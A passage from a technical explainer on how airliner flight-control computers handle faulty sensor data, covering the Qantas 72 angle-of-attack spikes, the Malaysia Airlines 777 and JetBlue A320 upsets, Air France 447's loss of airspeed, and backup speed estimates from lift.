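The A330's three primary flight control computers received an angle of attack from each of the three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) and sampled it every 40 ms. The algorithm that the ATSB describes can be set out in five steps:

1. Compare the three values.
2. If one source deviates too far from the others for more than 1 second, reject it.
3. If all three agree, use the average of values 1 and 2.
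4. If value 1 or value 2 deviates, use the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
5. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the next sample without checking it, then return to normal checking.

The third value was used only for comparison, as on the A320 family. The median of all three would have been safer against a single bad source, but an average of vanes 1 and 2 is more accurate in sideslip, when the aeroplane's nose points slightly to the left or right of its path. Sideslip makes the vanes on one side of the fuselage read too high and those on the other side too low.

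Suppose the true angle is α and the error from sideslip is s. Three vanes on two sides means that two of them must share a side. If vane 1 reads α + s and the other two read α − s, the median is α − s, so the error remains. Vanes 1 and 2 are on opposite sides, and their average is

[(α + s) + (α − s)] / 2 = α

Averaging improves accuracy, but half of any error in vane 1 or vane 2 enters the average. The A330 relied on the hold in step 4 to keep such errors out.

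The hold lasted 1.2 seconds, which was 0.2 seconds longer than the computer took to reject a source that failed and stayed wrong (1 second, or 25 samples). A source with a brief fault would probably be reading correctly again by the time the hold ended. In both cases the computer could accept the next sample safely. Step 5 also prevented the computer from using an old value indefinitely.

The algorithm did not account for a source that gave a false value, recovered, and gave another false value exactly when the hold ended. The recovery reset the 1-second count, so the computer did not reject the source. It then accepted the second false value without checking it.

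### The first pitch-down

The A330 was cruising at 37,000 ft from Singapore to Perth when ADIRU 1 began sending data spikes at 04:40:26 UTC. The autopilot disconnected soon afterwards, and the crew received many warnings, most of them false. The spikes in angle of attack did not change the flight path for the next two minutes, until the timing of two spikes allowed them to.

| Time from first spike | Value from ADIRU 1 | What the computers did | Angle of attack used |
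|---|---|---|---|
| Before | About 2.3° | Averaged values 1 and 2 | About 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike | Began to hold the last good average | About 2.3° |
| Less than 1 s | Back to normal | Kept ADIRU 1 in use and continued the hold | About 2.3° |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | Ended the hold and accepted the sample unchecked | About 26° |

The last figure is the average of a false value and a correct one:

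(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26.5 degrees

An airliner in cruise would be far into a stall at that angle. Two functions responded by moving the elevators to push the nose down. The high angle-of-attack protection contributed 4 degrees of elevator, and a function that counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high angles of attack and high Mach numbers contributed another 6. Both responses would have been correct if the angle had been real.

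The command lasted less than 2 seconds, but that is much longer than one 40 ms sample. This is probably because the second spike also started a hold when the last accepted average was already the false one, so the function meant to keep bad data out kept it in use.

The nose dropped to about 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aeroplane lost 650 ft, according to the ATSB's interim account. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts undone, and the cabin accelerated downwards so quickly that almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 needed hospital treatment.

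A second, milder pitch-down followed at 04:45:08. The nose dropped to 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost about 400 ft. The crew could not rule out a third pitch-down and had several badly hurt people on board, so they diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed at 05:32.

The other two ADIRUs worked normally during the flight. Having three flight control computers did not help either, because they all used the same algorithm. The computers could have rejected the second spike by comparing it with the readings from the other two vanes, a check they made on almost all other samples.

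### An altitude sent as an angle

The size of the 50.6-degree spike fits the ATSB's view that the ADIRU was probably attaching the wrong labels to some of its values. Under the ARINC 429 standard, which airliners widely use to send data between computers, a binary number expresses each value as a fraction of a fixed full scale, which is 131,072 ft for altitude and 180 degrees for angle of attack. If the altitude of 37,000 ft arrives with the label for angle of attack, the receiver calculates:

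37,000 / 131,072 × 180 ≈ 50.8 degrees

This is within about 0.2 degrees of the recorded spike, a difference that coarse recording of the angle could explain.

Such a message is hard to recognise as faulty because its label and value are each valid on their own. Each message also carries a parity bit, a simple check for transmission errors, but the check passes if the unit adds the bit after pairing a value with the wrong label.

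The ADIRU had built-in tests for almost every problem its designers expected, but none was designed to detect this fault in the air data. The unit detected the fault only in its inertial data, which had more systematic errors as well as spikes, and the flight control computers continued to use its air data.

Ignoring all data from a unit with a known fault would have excluded the spikes. It would also have discarded good air data in the more common case where only the inertial sensors have failed. An ADIRU's air data and inertial functions are separate partly so that an aeroplane can lose one and keep the other. However, both depended on the central processor module, the probable source of the mislabelling, so a fault in one was some evidence that the other was unreliable too.

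The investigators examined several possible triggers, namely software errors, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including interference from a naval communication station near Learmonth, and judged each unlikely. Another candidate was a single event effect, in which a high-energy particle from the atmosphere strikes a circuit and changes its state. The investigators had too little evidence to decide whether this had happened, but the ATSB identified such effects as a continuing risk for aircraft equipment.

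The ATSB knew of three cases of the fault in 128 million hours of operation, or about one in 43 million. The other two cases, in September 2006 and December 2008, did not lead to a pitch-down. The 2006 case involved the same unit on the same aeroplane as Qantas 72. If every unit had been equally likely to fail, this repeat would have been very unlikely, because a unit with 50,000 hours of use, for example, would account for only about 1 in 2,500 of the total hours. The ATSB thought it likely that a small number of units had a hardware weakness. The average rate met Airbus's specification, but it was a poor guide to the risk on an aeroplane carrying one of those units.

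### Why tests did not expose the weakness

In 1991, flight tests revealed a problem with the way an earlier version of the algorithm handled angle of attack. Airbus changed the algorithm to fix the problem, but the change made it vulnerable to a second spike. Peer reviews, a system safety assessment, simulations and tests in 1991 and 1992 did not reveal this weakness.

The design handled the faults an engineer would normally test first. It rejected a source that failed permanently, because the source was wrong for more than 1 second. A single spike ended during the hold. A test with several spikes would also pass unless one of them was present at a particular 40 ms sample. The ATSB found that Airbus had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes. The ADIRU's manufacturer had not identified this type of failure in its safety analysis, and nobody had seen it in service.

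A simple calculation shows why frequency matters so much. Suppose that spikes last d seconds and arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second. For each spike, the probability that another is present 1.2 seconds later is about λd, as long as λd is small. The rate of dangerous pairs is therefore about:

λ × λd = λ²d

With one 0.1-second spike per hour, a dangerous pair would occur about once in 36,000 hours. With one every ten seconds, dangerous pairs would occur 3.6 times per hour. Making the spikes 360 times as frequent thus produces almost 130,000 times as many dangerous pairs. These rates are illustrative, and the spikes from a real failing unit need not arrive at random. The example shows how an algorithm can handle thousands of separate spikes in tests and then fail within minutes when a unit sends them repeatedly.

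More random tests would have been an inefficient way to find this problem, but a tester who knew that the computer accepted a sample unchecked after 1.2 seconds could have put a spike there. The ATSB called for more research into how engineers and safety analysts evaluate complex designs, and into the tools, training and guidance they use, rather than treating the problem as one company's carelessness.

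### Closing the gap

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for handling the same ADIRU fault. Switching a faulty unit off stops the spikes, and in the known cases the units worked normally after being switched off and on again. Airbus then redesigned the angle-of-attack algorithm so that a similar series of spikes would not pitch the aeroplane down, and improved the processing of other ADIRU data. The ATSB was satisfied that this would prevent the same type of accident. The ADIRU's manufacturer also changed the built-in tests so that they were more likely to detect data transmission errors.

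The most direct way to close this kind of gap is to check the first sample after a hold as strictly as any other. If it still disagrees with the other two sources, the computer can leave that source out and use the two that agree. On the A330 this might bring back some error from sideslip, but an error of one or two degrees would be much less dangerous than one of 24. A strict rate limit on the accepted value would also stop a single bad sample from having a large effect.

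Neither change deals with the faulty unit, which could keep sending spikes for the rest of the flight. To reject it, the computer needs a longer memory than a timer that resets to zero after every good sample. One option is a counter that rises quickly and falls slowly. Suppose it adds 1 for each bad sample and subtracts 0.01 for each good one, and the computer rejects the source when the count passes 25. A continuous fault still reaches the limit in just over a second. If a five-sample spike arrives every ten seconds, each spike adds 5 to the count, which then falls by about 2.5 before the next. The computer rejects the source on the ninth spike, about 80 seconds after the first.

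In turbulence, a counter with a long memory could reject a good vane, because gusts can make healthy vanes disagree briefly many times in a few minutes and the counter would add these disagreements up. A designer would have to set the counter's parameters using recorded flights in turbulence as well as simulated faults.

### Malaysia Airlines, 2005: a rejected sensor returns

An earlier upset off Western Australia shows what can happen if a computer stops excluding a source it has found to be faulty. On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through about 38,000 ft after leaving Perth for Kuala Lumpur. The crew's displays indicated that it was close to both its highest and its lowest safe speed. The aeroplane then pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 ft, its speed fell from 270 to 158 kt, and the stall warning sounded. The crew regained control and returned to Perth,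 and nobody was hurt.

The false data concerned acceleration, not angle of attack. The 777's ADIRU contained several accelerometers so that it could keep working after one failed. One failed in 2001 and began to give readings that were too high. The unit excluded it and worked normally for four years. On the day of the upset, a second accelerometer failed. A software error then allowed the unit to use the one that had failed in 2001, and the flight computers and autopilot received false accelerations.

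| | Malaysia Airlines, 2005 | Qantas 72, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| False quantity | Acceleration | Angle of attack |
| Type of fault | Lasting error in an accelerometer | Brief spikes from a processor |
| Earlier evidence against the source | Failure detected in 2001 | Two minutes of spikes and a fault message for inertial data |
| Why the false value got through | Software allowed a rejected sensor back into use | Computer accepted a sample unchecked after a hold |
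| Direction of the upset | Nose up | Nose down |

In both cases a computer used data from a source despite having evidence against it. On the Qantas A330, the persistence time was too long to reject a source that kept recovering. On the Malaysian 777, the software correctly identified the faulty accelerometer, but its exclusion of that sensor then failed, so a shorter persistence time would have made no difference.

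The 777 case also shows the danger of leaving a known fault in place because the system can tolerate it. The unit still met its requirements with one accelerometer out. But the longer it stayed in service, the more likely a second accelerometer was to fail, and when one did, the software followed a path that normal flights never used.

### JetBlue, 2025: corruption inside the flight control computer

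On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 carrying 124 people from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 ft in smooth air. It lost only about 100 ft, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces US accident records. The crew diverted to Tampa. The accident shows that a sudden pitch-down can injure people even when the aeroplane loses little altitude.

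The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The airline's technicians traced the fault to ELAC 2, which they replaced. According to their report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* (2026), the autopilot stayed on throughout.

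Airbus examined the design and found a weakness in one combination of hardware and software, the ELAC B computer running version L104. On 28 November it alerted airlines that exposure to solar flares could affect this combination. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command, far enough to overload the aeroplane's structure. AeroMorning reports that earlier software on the same hardware did not have the problem, and neither did a newer computer, ELAC E.

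The proposed mechanism resembles the single event effect that the ATSB had considered for Qantas 72. A particle that strikes a memory circuit can turn a 0 into a 1. The size of the resulting error depends on which binary digit changes. In an angle stored on a scale of 180 degrees, the largest digits stand for 90, 45 and 22.5 degrees, and the smallest for a few hundredths of a degree. Changing the 45-degree digit would turn 2.3 degrees into 47.3. The angle is only an illustration, since Airbus referred only to corrupted data that the flight controls need.

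A filter on incoming sensor data cannot detect this kind of error if it happens after the data have passed through the filter. Even when all the vanes are right and the messages carry the correct labels, the value can still change in the computer's memory. That computer or another one then has to detect the error, for example by storing extra digits that reveal a change, repeating a calculation, or comparing the commands that two computers produce. Software can provide some of these checks, which may be why the same hardware was acceptable with one software version and not with the next. Neither Airbus's alert nor the regulators' orders explain the difference.

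### The recall and the open investigation

EASA made the change compulsory on the day of Airbus's alert. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aeroplane's next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. The approved replacement was an ELAC B with the earlier software, version L103+.

About 6,000 aircraft needed the work, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). The software fix, which the article describes as essentially the reversal of a recent update, took a few hours at most. About 1,000 older jets needed new hardware and had to stay on the ground longer, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). Within days, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid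 Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

The recall was fast because airlines already had a version of the software that worked. The A330's weakness dated from before the type entered service, so Airbus had no earlier version to return to and had to design a new algorithm. The recall was also fast because Airbus believed that a larger movement of the elevators could break the aeroplane, although the JetBlue flight lost less height than Qantas 72 and had no serious injuries.

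The FAA sent the US order to operators as an emergency measure, then published it in the Federal Register on 5 January 2026 as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). Airbus later revised its instructions, and EASA (2026) proposed a new directive on the same fault. In the directive that followed, EASA (2026) still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

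The NTSB has also been more cautious than Airbus was in its public explanation. It refers to a concern with the design of the ELAC software and does not name solar radiation as the cause. Investigators examined the computers at Thales, which made them, and sent other components to their manufacturers. The NTSB later brought in Germany's BFU, with the sensor manufacturer Northrop Grumman LITEF as the BFU's technical adviser. The NTSB Reports entry lists the investigation as ongoing.

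Passengers who sued JetBlue and Airbus in federal court in Tampa dispute the radiation explanation. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their unproven claim that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot fault during switches between ELACs. Both explanations could be right, since corrupted data might cause one computer to fail and the aeroplane might then pitch down as another takes over. If the switch itself caused the pitch-down, however, protecting the computer's memory against radiation would not be enough, because any other failure that led to a switch could have the same effect.

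## Rejecting air data and changing control law: Air France 447

On Qantas 72 and the A321 near Pamplona, computers moved the controls in response to false data. Those accidents seem to call for computers that reject bad data, as the computers did on Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Within about two seconds of the first disturbance, they detected that the airspeed data were unreliable, disconnected the autopilot and left the pilots to fly by hand. All three airspeed readings were correct again about a minute later, but by then the aeroplane was stalling. It fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board.

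### What the sidestick commands in each law

The control law determines how an A330's flight control computers carry out the pilot's sidestick commands. The BEA report describes four laws:

| Law | Moving the stick forward or back sets | Moving it sideways sets | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, high speed and angle of attack |
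| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Fewer limits; a stall warning replaces the limit on angle of attack |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Fewer limits; a stall warning replaces the limit on angle of attack |
| Direct | Position of the elevators | Position of ailerons and spoilers | None, apart from warnings |

Only in normal law can a pilot hold the sidestick fully back without stalling the wing.

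Alternate law removes the limit on angle of attack but keeps the automatic trimming. With the stick centred, the computers keep the load factor (lift divided by weight) near 1 and trim the stabiliser, so the aeroplane tends to stay on its path even as it slows down. An aeroplane with conventional controls lowers its nose as it loses speed unless the pilot pulls back or trims. Automatic trimming can therefore hide a loss of speed from the pilot.

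Boeing's 777 and 787 have normal, secondary and direct modes. In normal mode, stall protection makes the control column heavier, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can override it. A loss of air data can trigger secondary mode, which removes this protection. Bad air data can therefore remove a safeguard on both Airbus and Boeing aircraft, although Boeing's was never an absolute limit.

### How the A330 decides that its airspeed is unusable

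The A330's three primary flight control computers normally use the median of the three airspeeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and use the average of the remaining pair. If those two then diverge, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2 law.

A separate check covers the case where ice blocks two probes at once and their low speed readings outvote the correct one. If the voted speed falls by more than 30 kt in one second, the computers change to alternate 2 law.

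At cruising altitude, a drop of 30 kt in calibrated airspeed corresponds to about 50 kt in true airspeed. Losing that much in a second would require a deceleration of about 2.7 g, which no airliner can reach in normal flight. The check therefore detects the fault without a correct source to compare with. However, it would miss a gradual blockage in which the speeds measured by two probes fell together more slowly.

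The two computers that run the autopilot and automatic thrust also run the flight director, a pair of bars on each pilot's display that show how to move the sidestick to follow a target. These computers make their own comparison and need at least two valid air data sources and two valid inertial sources. If neither computer has enough valid sources, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect and the bars disappear. The bars return automatically when two sources agree again for about a second, but the autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot re-engages them.

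### The first minute

The aeroplane was cruising at 35,000 ft at night, near storm clouds. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The automatic thrust had just reduced power slightly to slow the aeroplane to Mach 0.80. The sequence below combines flight recorder data with fault messages that investigators recovered from the onboard computers.

| Time (UTC) on 1 June | Data | Response of the computers |
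|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04–05 | Speeds from ADR 2 and ADR 1 fall | Autopilot disconnects; alternate 2 law begins |
| 02:10:07–10 | Speed from ADR 3 falls; ADR 1 falls again | Automatic thrust disconnects; flight-director bars disappear |
| 02:10:10–13 | Angle of attack exceeds the warning threshold | Stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 02:10:17–47 | Sources repeatedly agree and disagree | Bars return four times |
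| 02:10:36 | Captain's side shows a correct 223 kt | Alternate 2 law continues |
| 02:10:51 | Angle of attack reaches about 6 degrees | Stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 02:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree at 185 kt | Alternate 2 law continues |
| About 02:11:45 | All three measured speeds are below 60 kt | Stall warning stops |

ADR 3 was apparently still reporting the correct speed when the control law changed. The other two speeds were low, which was enough to lower the median, and the 30 kt check detected the drop.

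As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aeroplane into a right bank that reached 8.4 degrees in two seconds. The co-pilot flying made large roll corrections, in a control law that airline pilots rarely use, and also pulled back. The nose rose from about 2.5 degrees above the horizon to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The BEA considers surprise a likely reason for the first pull. The false data may have contributed, because the low Mach number made the displayed altitude drop by about 330 ft and produced a displayed descent rate of about 600 ft per minute. A pilot who wanted to return to 35,000 ft would have pulled up.

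The climb reached 7,000 ft per minute, and the aeroplane gained about 3,000 ft. If thrust exactly balances drag, the speed after such a climb follows from the conservation of energy:

v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

Here v₁ and v₂ are the true airspeeds before and after, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height gained. The exchange alone would reduce calibrated airspeed from 275 kt to about 205 kt. The recorded speed fell to 185 kt, partly because thrust did not balance drag. When the automatic thrust disconnected, the engines stayed locked at the reduced setting it had just commanded, about 84% of full fan speed. Level flight needed about 95%. A pilot cancelled the thrust lock 13 seconds later.

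The false Mach numbers also cut short the early stall warnings. All three probes had probably iced up, so the computed Mach numbers fell and the warning threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack. At the true Mach number, the second warning should have lasted until about 02:10:15.5, and another should have sounded from 02:10:17 to 02:10:19. The crew heard only two fragments, which made the warning easier to dismiss.

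When the continuous stall warning began, the pilot flying applied full thrust but kept pulling back. Two seconds later, vibrations began that were probably stall buffet. The aeroplane reached an angle of attack of about 10 degrees at 02:10:57. Test pilots on later flights found the buffet at that angle strong enough to deter them from pulling back further. At the top of the climb, near 38,000 ft, the accident aeroplane's angle of attack was 16 degrees.

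Meanwhile, the automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and the stabiliser stayed there until the end of the flight. The A330 has another control law, for abnormal attitudes, which has no automatic trim and so would have stopped the trimming. But because the computers had rejected all three air data sources, only inertial data such as bank angle could activate that law, and those never reached the required values.

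### Guidance that came back by itself

The flight-director bars returned as soon as two speeds agreed, but their targets had changed. Before the failure, they had provided guidance to hold the cruising altitude. At 02:10:26 they reappeared with a target climb of 6,000 ft per minute, about the aeroplane's actual climb rate at that moment. From 02:10:47 the target was a climb of 1,400 ft per minute, and the bars stayed on for 53 seconds.

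The stall warning was sounding for most of that time. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the flight director bars called for a nose-up attitude. The BEA investigators thought it likely that the bars influenced the pilot flying, although nobody can tell from the recordings whether he was following them. Pilots are supposed to switch the flight directors off for this reason as part of the unreliable airspeed procedure, but the crew had not started it.

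The logic for restoring the bars checked only whether enough data sources were valid. It should also have checked whether the new target made sense. A climb of 6,000 ft per minute near the aeroplane's maximum altitude was a poor target to hold after a disturbance that had already caused the computers to abandon normal law.

### The 60-knot rule

An angle-of-attack vane lines up with the airflow only if the flow is strong enough. On a parked or slowly taxiing aeroplane it can point in any direction, which could cause false stall warnings. The A330's designers therefore made the system treat all three angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 kt. Without a valid reading, the stall warning could not sound.

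At about 02:11:45, the aeroplane was near 35,000 ft and falling at roughly 10,000 ft per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. At that angle, air meets a pitot probe from well below instead of head-on, so the measured speed can be far too low. All three measured speeds dropped below 60 kt, and the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds.

The vanes still had plenty of airflow. The last recorded values, for example, were a ground speed of 107 kt and a descent of 10,912 ft per minute, which is about 108 kt. Ignoring wind, the speed through the air was:

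√(107² + 108²) ≈ 152 kt

The aeroplane was therefore descending at about 45 degrees with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon, which implies an angle of attack of about 61 degrees. The measured airspeeds were low because of the angle at which the air met the aeroplane, but the rule treated them as a sign of too little airflow.

The rule also reversed the link between the pilots' actions and the warning:

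| Pilot's action | Angle of attack | Measured speed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the nose | Increases | Can fall below 60 kt on all three sources | Stops |
| Lower the nose | Decreases, but the wing is still stalled | Can rise above 60 kt on at least one source | Starts again |

Soon after 02:12, the pilot flying moved the sidestick forward. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid, and the stall warning returned. To a pilot who did not know the rule, the correct input seemed to have set off the warning. The warning came back ten times before the recording ended, and the investigators found that two of those returns correlated with a nose-up input. Every valid angle of attack after 02:12 was at least 35 degrees.

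The rule did not cause the stall, and removing it might not have saved the aeroplane. The crew had already heard 54 seconds of continuous stall warning without lowering the nose enough. The BEA says that by 02:12 only a very determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered. The rule may have affected the captain most, because he re-entered the cockpit about three seconds before the warning stopped. The BEA says the warning's later starts and stops certainly made his analysis more confused.

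The rule had little value in flight. If ice blocks all three probes in cruise, the true airspeed is still high and the vanes still work. If the aeroplane really is that slow, it has stalled or is about to. Neither case justifies silencing the warning. A designer could have applied the rule only on the ground, or kept the warning on if the last valid angle was far beyond the stall.

### What happened on other flights

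The BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew later re-engaged it. In 12 cases, the aeroplane stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of valid speed was 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

All 13 aeroplanes stayed within their safe limits. Altitude varied by about 1,000 ft or less, except in five deliberate descents, one of which was 3,500 ft. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, only one of which followed a distinct movement of the controls. The others resulted from turbulence at cruising speed, where the margin to the warning is small. Many crews in similar events thought the warning was wrong, so the reaction on Air France 447 was not unusual.

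None of the crews appears to have used the immediate actions for unreliable airspeed, which include setting a pitch attitude of 5 degrees and a known thrust. Four crews did not recognise that their airspeed readings were unreliable. These flights ended safely mainly because the pilots kept the aeroplane close to its cruise attitude or descended.

A TAM flight in November 2003 came closer to an accident. The BEA left it out of the 13 because it had no crew report. After at least two of the A330's pitot probes iced up at 36,000 ft, the autopilot disconnected and both pilots pulled back, one as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees above the horizon and the angle of attack to 10 degrees. This first reaction was much like that on Air France 447, but the TAM crew responded to the stall warnings with strong nose-down inputs, and the altitude varied by less than 600 ft.

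### Whether the automation was right to let go

Good evidence supports disconnecting functions that depend on airspeed. In two of the 13 cases, the automatic thrust stayed on, and engine fan speed swung between 48% and 100%. In two others, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. The BEA warns that an autopilot using a falsely low speed could make control movements unsuited to the true speed. Near Pamplona, a protection that kept acting on false data pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands.

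The disconnection did not itself put Air France 447 into a climb. In the BEA's simulation without the pilot's inputs, the aeroplane gradually rolled, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The 13 other crews had managed to fly by hand after the same kind of failure.

Critics can reply that the design offered no intermediate step. The inertial sensors still measured pitch and bank correctly, so a computer could have held the wings level and kept a safe pitch and thrust for a minute or two, much as the pilots were supposed to do under the written procedure. Most such failures are short, and the crew would have had time to find the cause. A fixed pitch and thrust do not guarantee a safe speed if turbulence or icing lasts, but this mode would not have depended on two surprised people remembering a procedure that the crews in the other events did not use.

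The loss of the angle-of-attack limit can also be criticized, because the vanes were working. The limit depends on Mach number, so a falsely low Mach reading would have made it act late, but it might still have stopped the angle well short of 40 degrees. However, Airbus would have had to show that the limit could not wrongly push the nose down under some other combination of faults, such as frozen vanes and blocked probes.

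The weakest part of the design was the information it gave the crew. The check that triggered alternate law is meant to detect several blocked pitot probes, so the computers had information that pointed to the cause, but the cockpit display showed no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. The crew saw a list of consequences, including a maximum speed but no minimum. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

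On this evidence, the computers correctly stopped using the airspeed data to control the aeroplane. They should have given the crew the reason, and they should not have restored the flight-director bars without a pilot's agreement. An automatic hold of pitch and thrust is a plausible remedy, but nobody can show from one accident that it would have worked. Later aircraft can also give pilots a backup speed scale that does not use the pitot probes.

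### Warnings before the accident and changes after it

Airbus had classed a sudden drop in several airspeed readings as "major", reasoning that airlines trained their crews in the procedure. Boeing likewise rated MCAS on the assumption that pilots would respond as expected. Both ratings affected how urgently anyone had to remove the cause.

Reports of the fault were increasing. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus of 16 cases on A330s and A340s in which water or ice might have blocked at least two probes, and nine of these happened in 2008. The certification standard for icing covered supercooled water up to 30,000 ft and down to −40 °C, but not dense ice crystals at 35,000 ft. After two cases, Air Caraïbes decided to replace the probes on all its A330s with a newer model. EASA reviewed the events with Airbus but decided not to make the change compulsory. It confirmed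 this in a letter on 30 March 2009, two months before the accident.

The BEA issued 41 recommendations, several of them about the behaviour of the automation. It asked EASA to review whether flight-director bars should return without crew action, and to make them disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning. It also asked EASA to review how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low, and to consider a dedicated warning when a monitor such as the pitot check triggers. It asked both EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display for pilots. The BEA also called for more training in manual flying at high altitude.

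The courts took much longer to rule on legal responsibility. In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. The court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026) reports that the acquittal still left the companies civilly liable. Prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but they later appealed and, in November 2025, requested convictions.

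On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus, found them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, who called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen" and said the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain" in which the pilots acted.

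This goes further than the BEA, which lists the pilots' actions among the causes and does not assign blame. According to AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*, Air France was accused of failing to train crews for iced probes, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines or to ensure such training. The conviction is therefore little evidence about whether the computers should have changed control law, but it bears on the design's assumption that a crew would be ready to take over. Both companies said they would appeal.

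## Backup speed scales and estimates from independent physics

On Air France 447, ice reached all three pitot probes within seconds, so the crew could not get a reliable speed by comparing them. The angle-of-attack vanes, inertial sensors and engines were still working. None of them measures airspeed, but a computer can estimate it from their data, because an aeroplane of known weight can hold level flight at a given angle of attack at only one speed.

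A plausibility check tests a measurement against physics or against measurements of a different kind. Voting tests whether three pitot probes agree, while a plausibility check might test whether the wings could support the aeroplane at the reported speed, given its weight and angle of attack. An article in Airbus' *Safety First* (2007) tells pilots to make similar checks, suspecting the speed reading if it does not fit the pitch attitude, thrust and climb rate, or the altitude reading if it does not fit the radio height.

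Sensors of different kinds are less likely than identical ones to fail from the same cause. *Evaluation of Sensor Failure Detection, Identification and Accommodation (SFDIA) Performance* (2014) points out that all the pitot tubes on an aeroplane meet the same weather. A pitot probe fails when something blocks its tube, and a vane fails when its pivot sticks, while accelerometers sit inside the fuselage, away from the ice. Using different kinds of sensor helps less when one cause can affect both. Ice can block pitot tubes, for example, and water also froze the vanes of two Airbus aircraft.

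### A wind that cannot be real

The BEA's example of a blocked pitot probe at 35,000 ft shows how a check across sensors can work. The inertial sensors do not use air pressure, so the ground speed stays correct at 431 kt while the computed headwind changes:

| | True airspeed | Ground speed | Headwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe clear | 461 kt | 431 kt | 30 kt |
| Probe blocked | 182 kt | 431 kt | −249 kt (a tailwind) |

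The calibrated airspeed on the pilots' displays falls from 272 to 97 kt, a value that an aeroplane could show on a take-off run. The computed wind is easier to recognise as false because it changes by 279 kt, equal to the error in true airspeed, and no real wind changes that much within a minute or two. The computed air temperature also rises by 23 °C without a descent, but this is not independent evidence, because the same false Mach number produces both changes.

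A small error is harder to detect this way. A partial blockage that lowers the computed true airspeed by 20 kt over a minute looks like an ordinary change of wind. A computer could also estimate the true airspeed by adding the last trusted headwind to the ground speed, 431 + 30 = 461 kt, but the estimate becomes less accurate as the aeroplane flies into different winds.

The A330 makes a cruder comparison of this kind on the runway. If airspeed is below 30 kt while ground speed is above 50 kt, a red flag replaces the speed scale. In July 2018, a Malaysia Airlines A330 began its take-off from Brisbane with covers on all three pitot probes. According to the ATSB, a support engineer had fitted them because wasps nest in probes there, and several people then missed or forgot them. The flag appeared as the aeroplane passed 50 kt, 27 seconds before it reached the highest speed at which the crew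 could safely have stopped. Two seconds after the flag appeared, the captain quietly said "speed", but the crew continued and took off without a usable airspeed.

### Speed from lift

In steady level flight, lift equals weight:

½ρV²S·CL(α) = W, and therefore V = √( 2W / (ρ S CL(α)) )

In a turn or a pull-up, the load factor n multiplies the weight. To use the formula, a computer needs the relationship between the lift coefficient CL and the angle of attack α, which is approximately linear at moderate angles.

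As an example, take an airliner with a mass of 200 tonnes, which weighs 1.962 million newtons, and a wing area of 360 m². Air density near 35,000 ft is about 0.38 kg/m³. Suppose that CL = 0.26 + 0.10α, with α in degrees, and that the vane reads 2.5 degrees. Then CL is 0.51 and:

V = √( 2 × 1,962,000 / (0.38 × 360 × 0.51) ) ≈ 237 m/s ≈ 461 kt

These illustrative values give the true airspeed of the BEA's example without using a pitot probe. Small errors in the inputs pass into the speed like this:

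ΔV / V ≈ ½ ΔW / W − ½ ΔCL / CL

| Error | Calculated speed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 10% too high | 484 kt | +23 kt |
| Angle of attack 1 degree too high | 422 kt | −39 kt |
| Angle of attack 1 degree too low | 514 kt | +53 kt |

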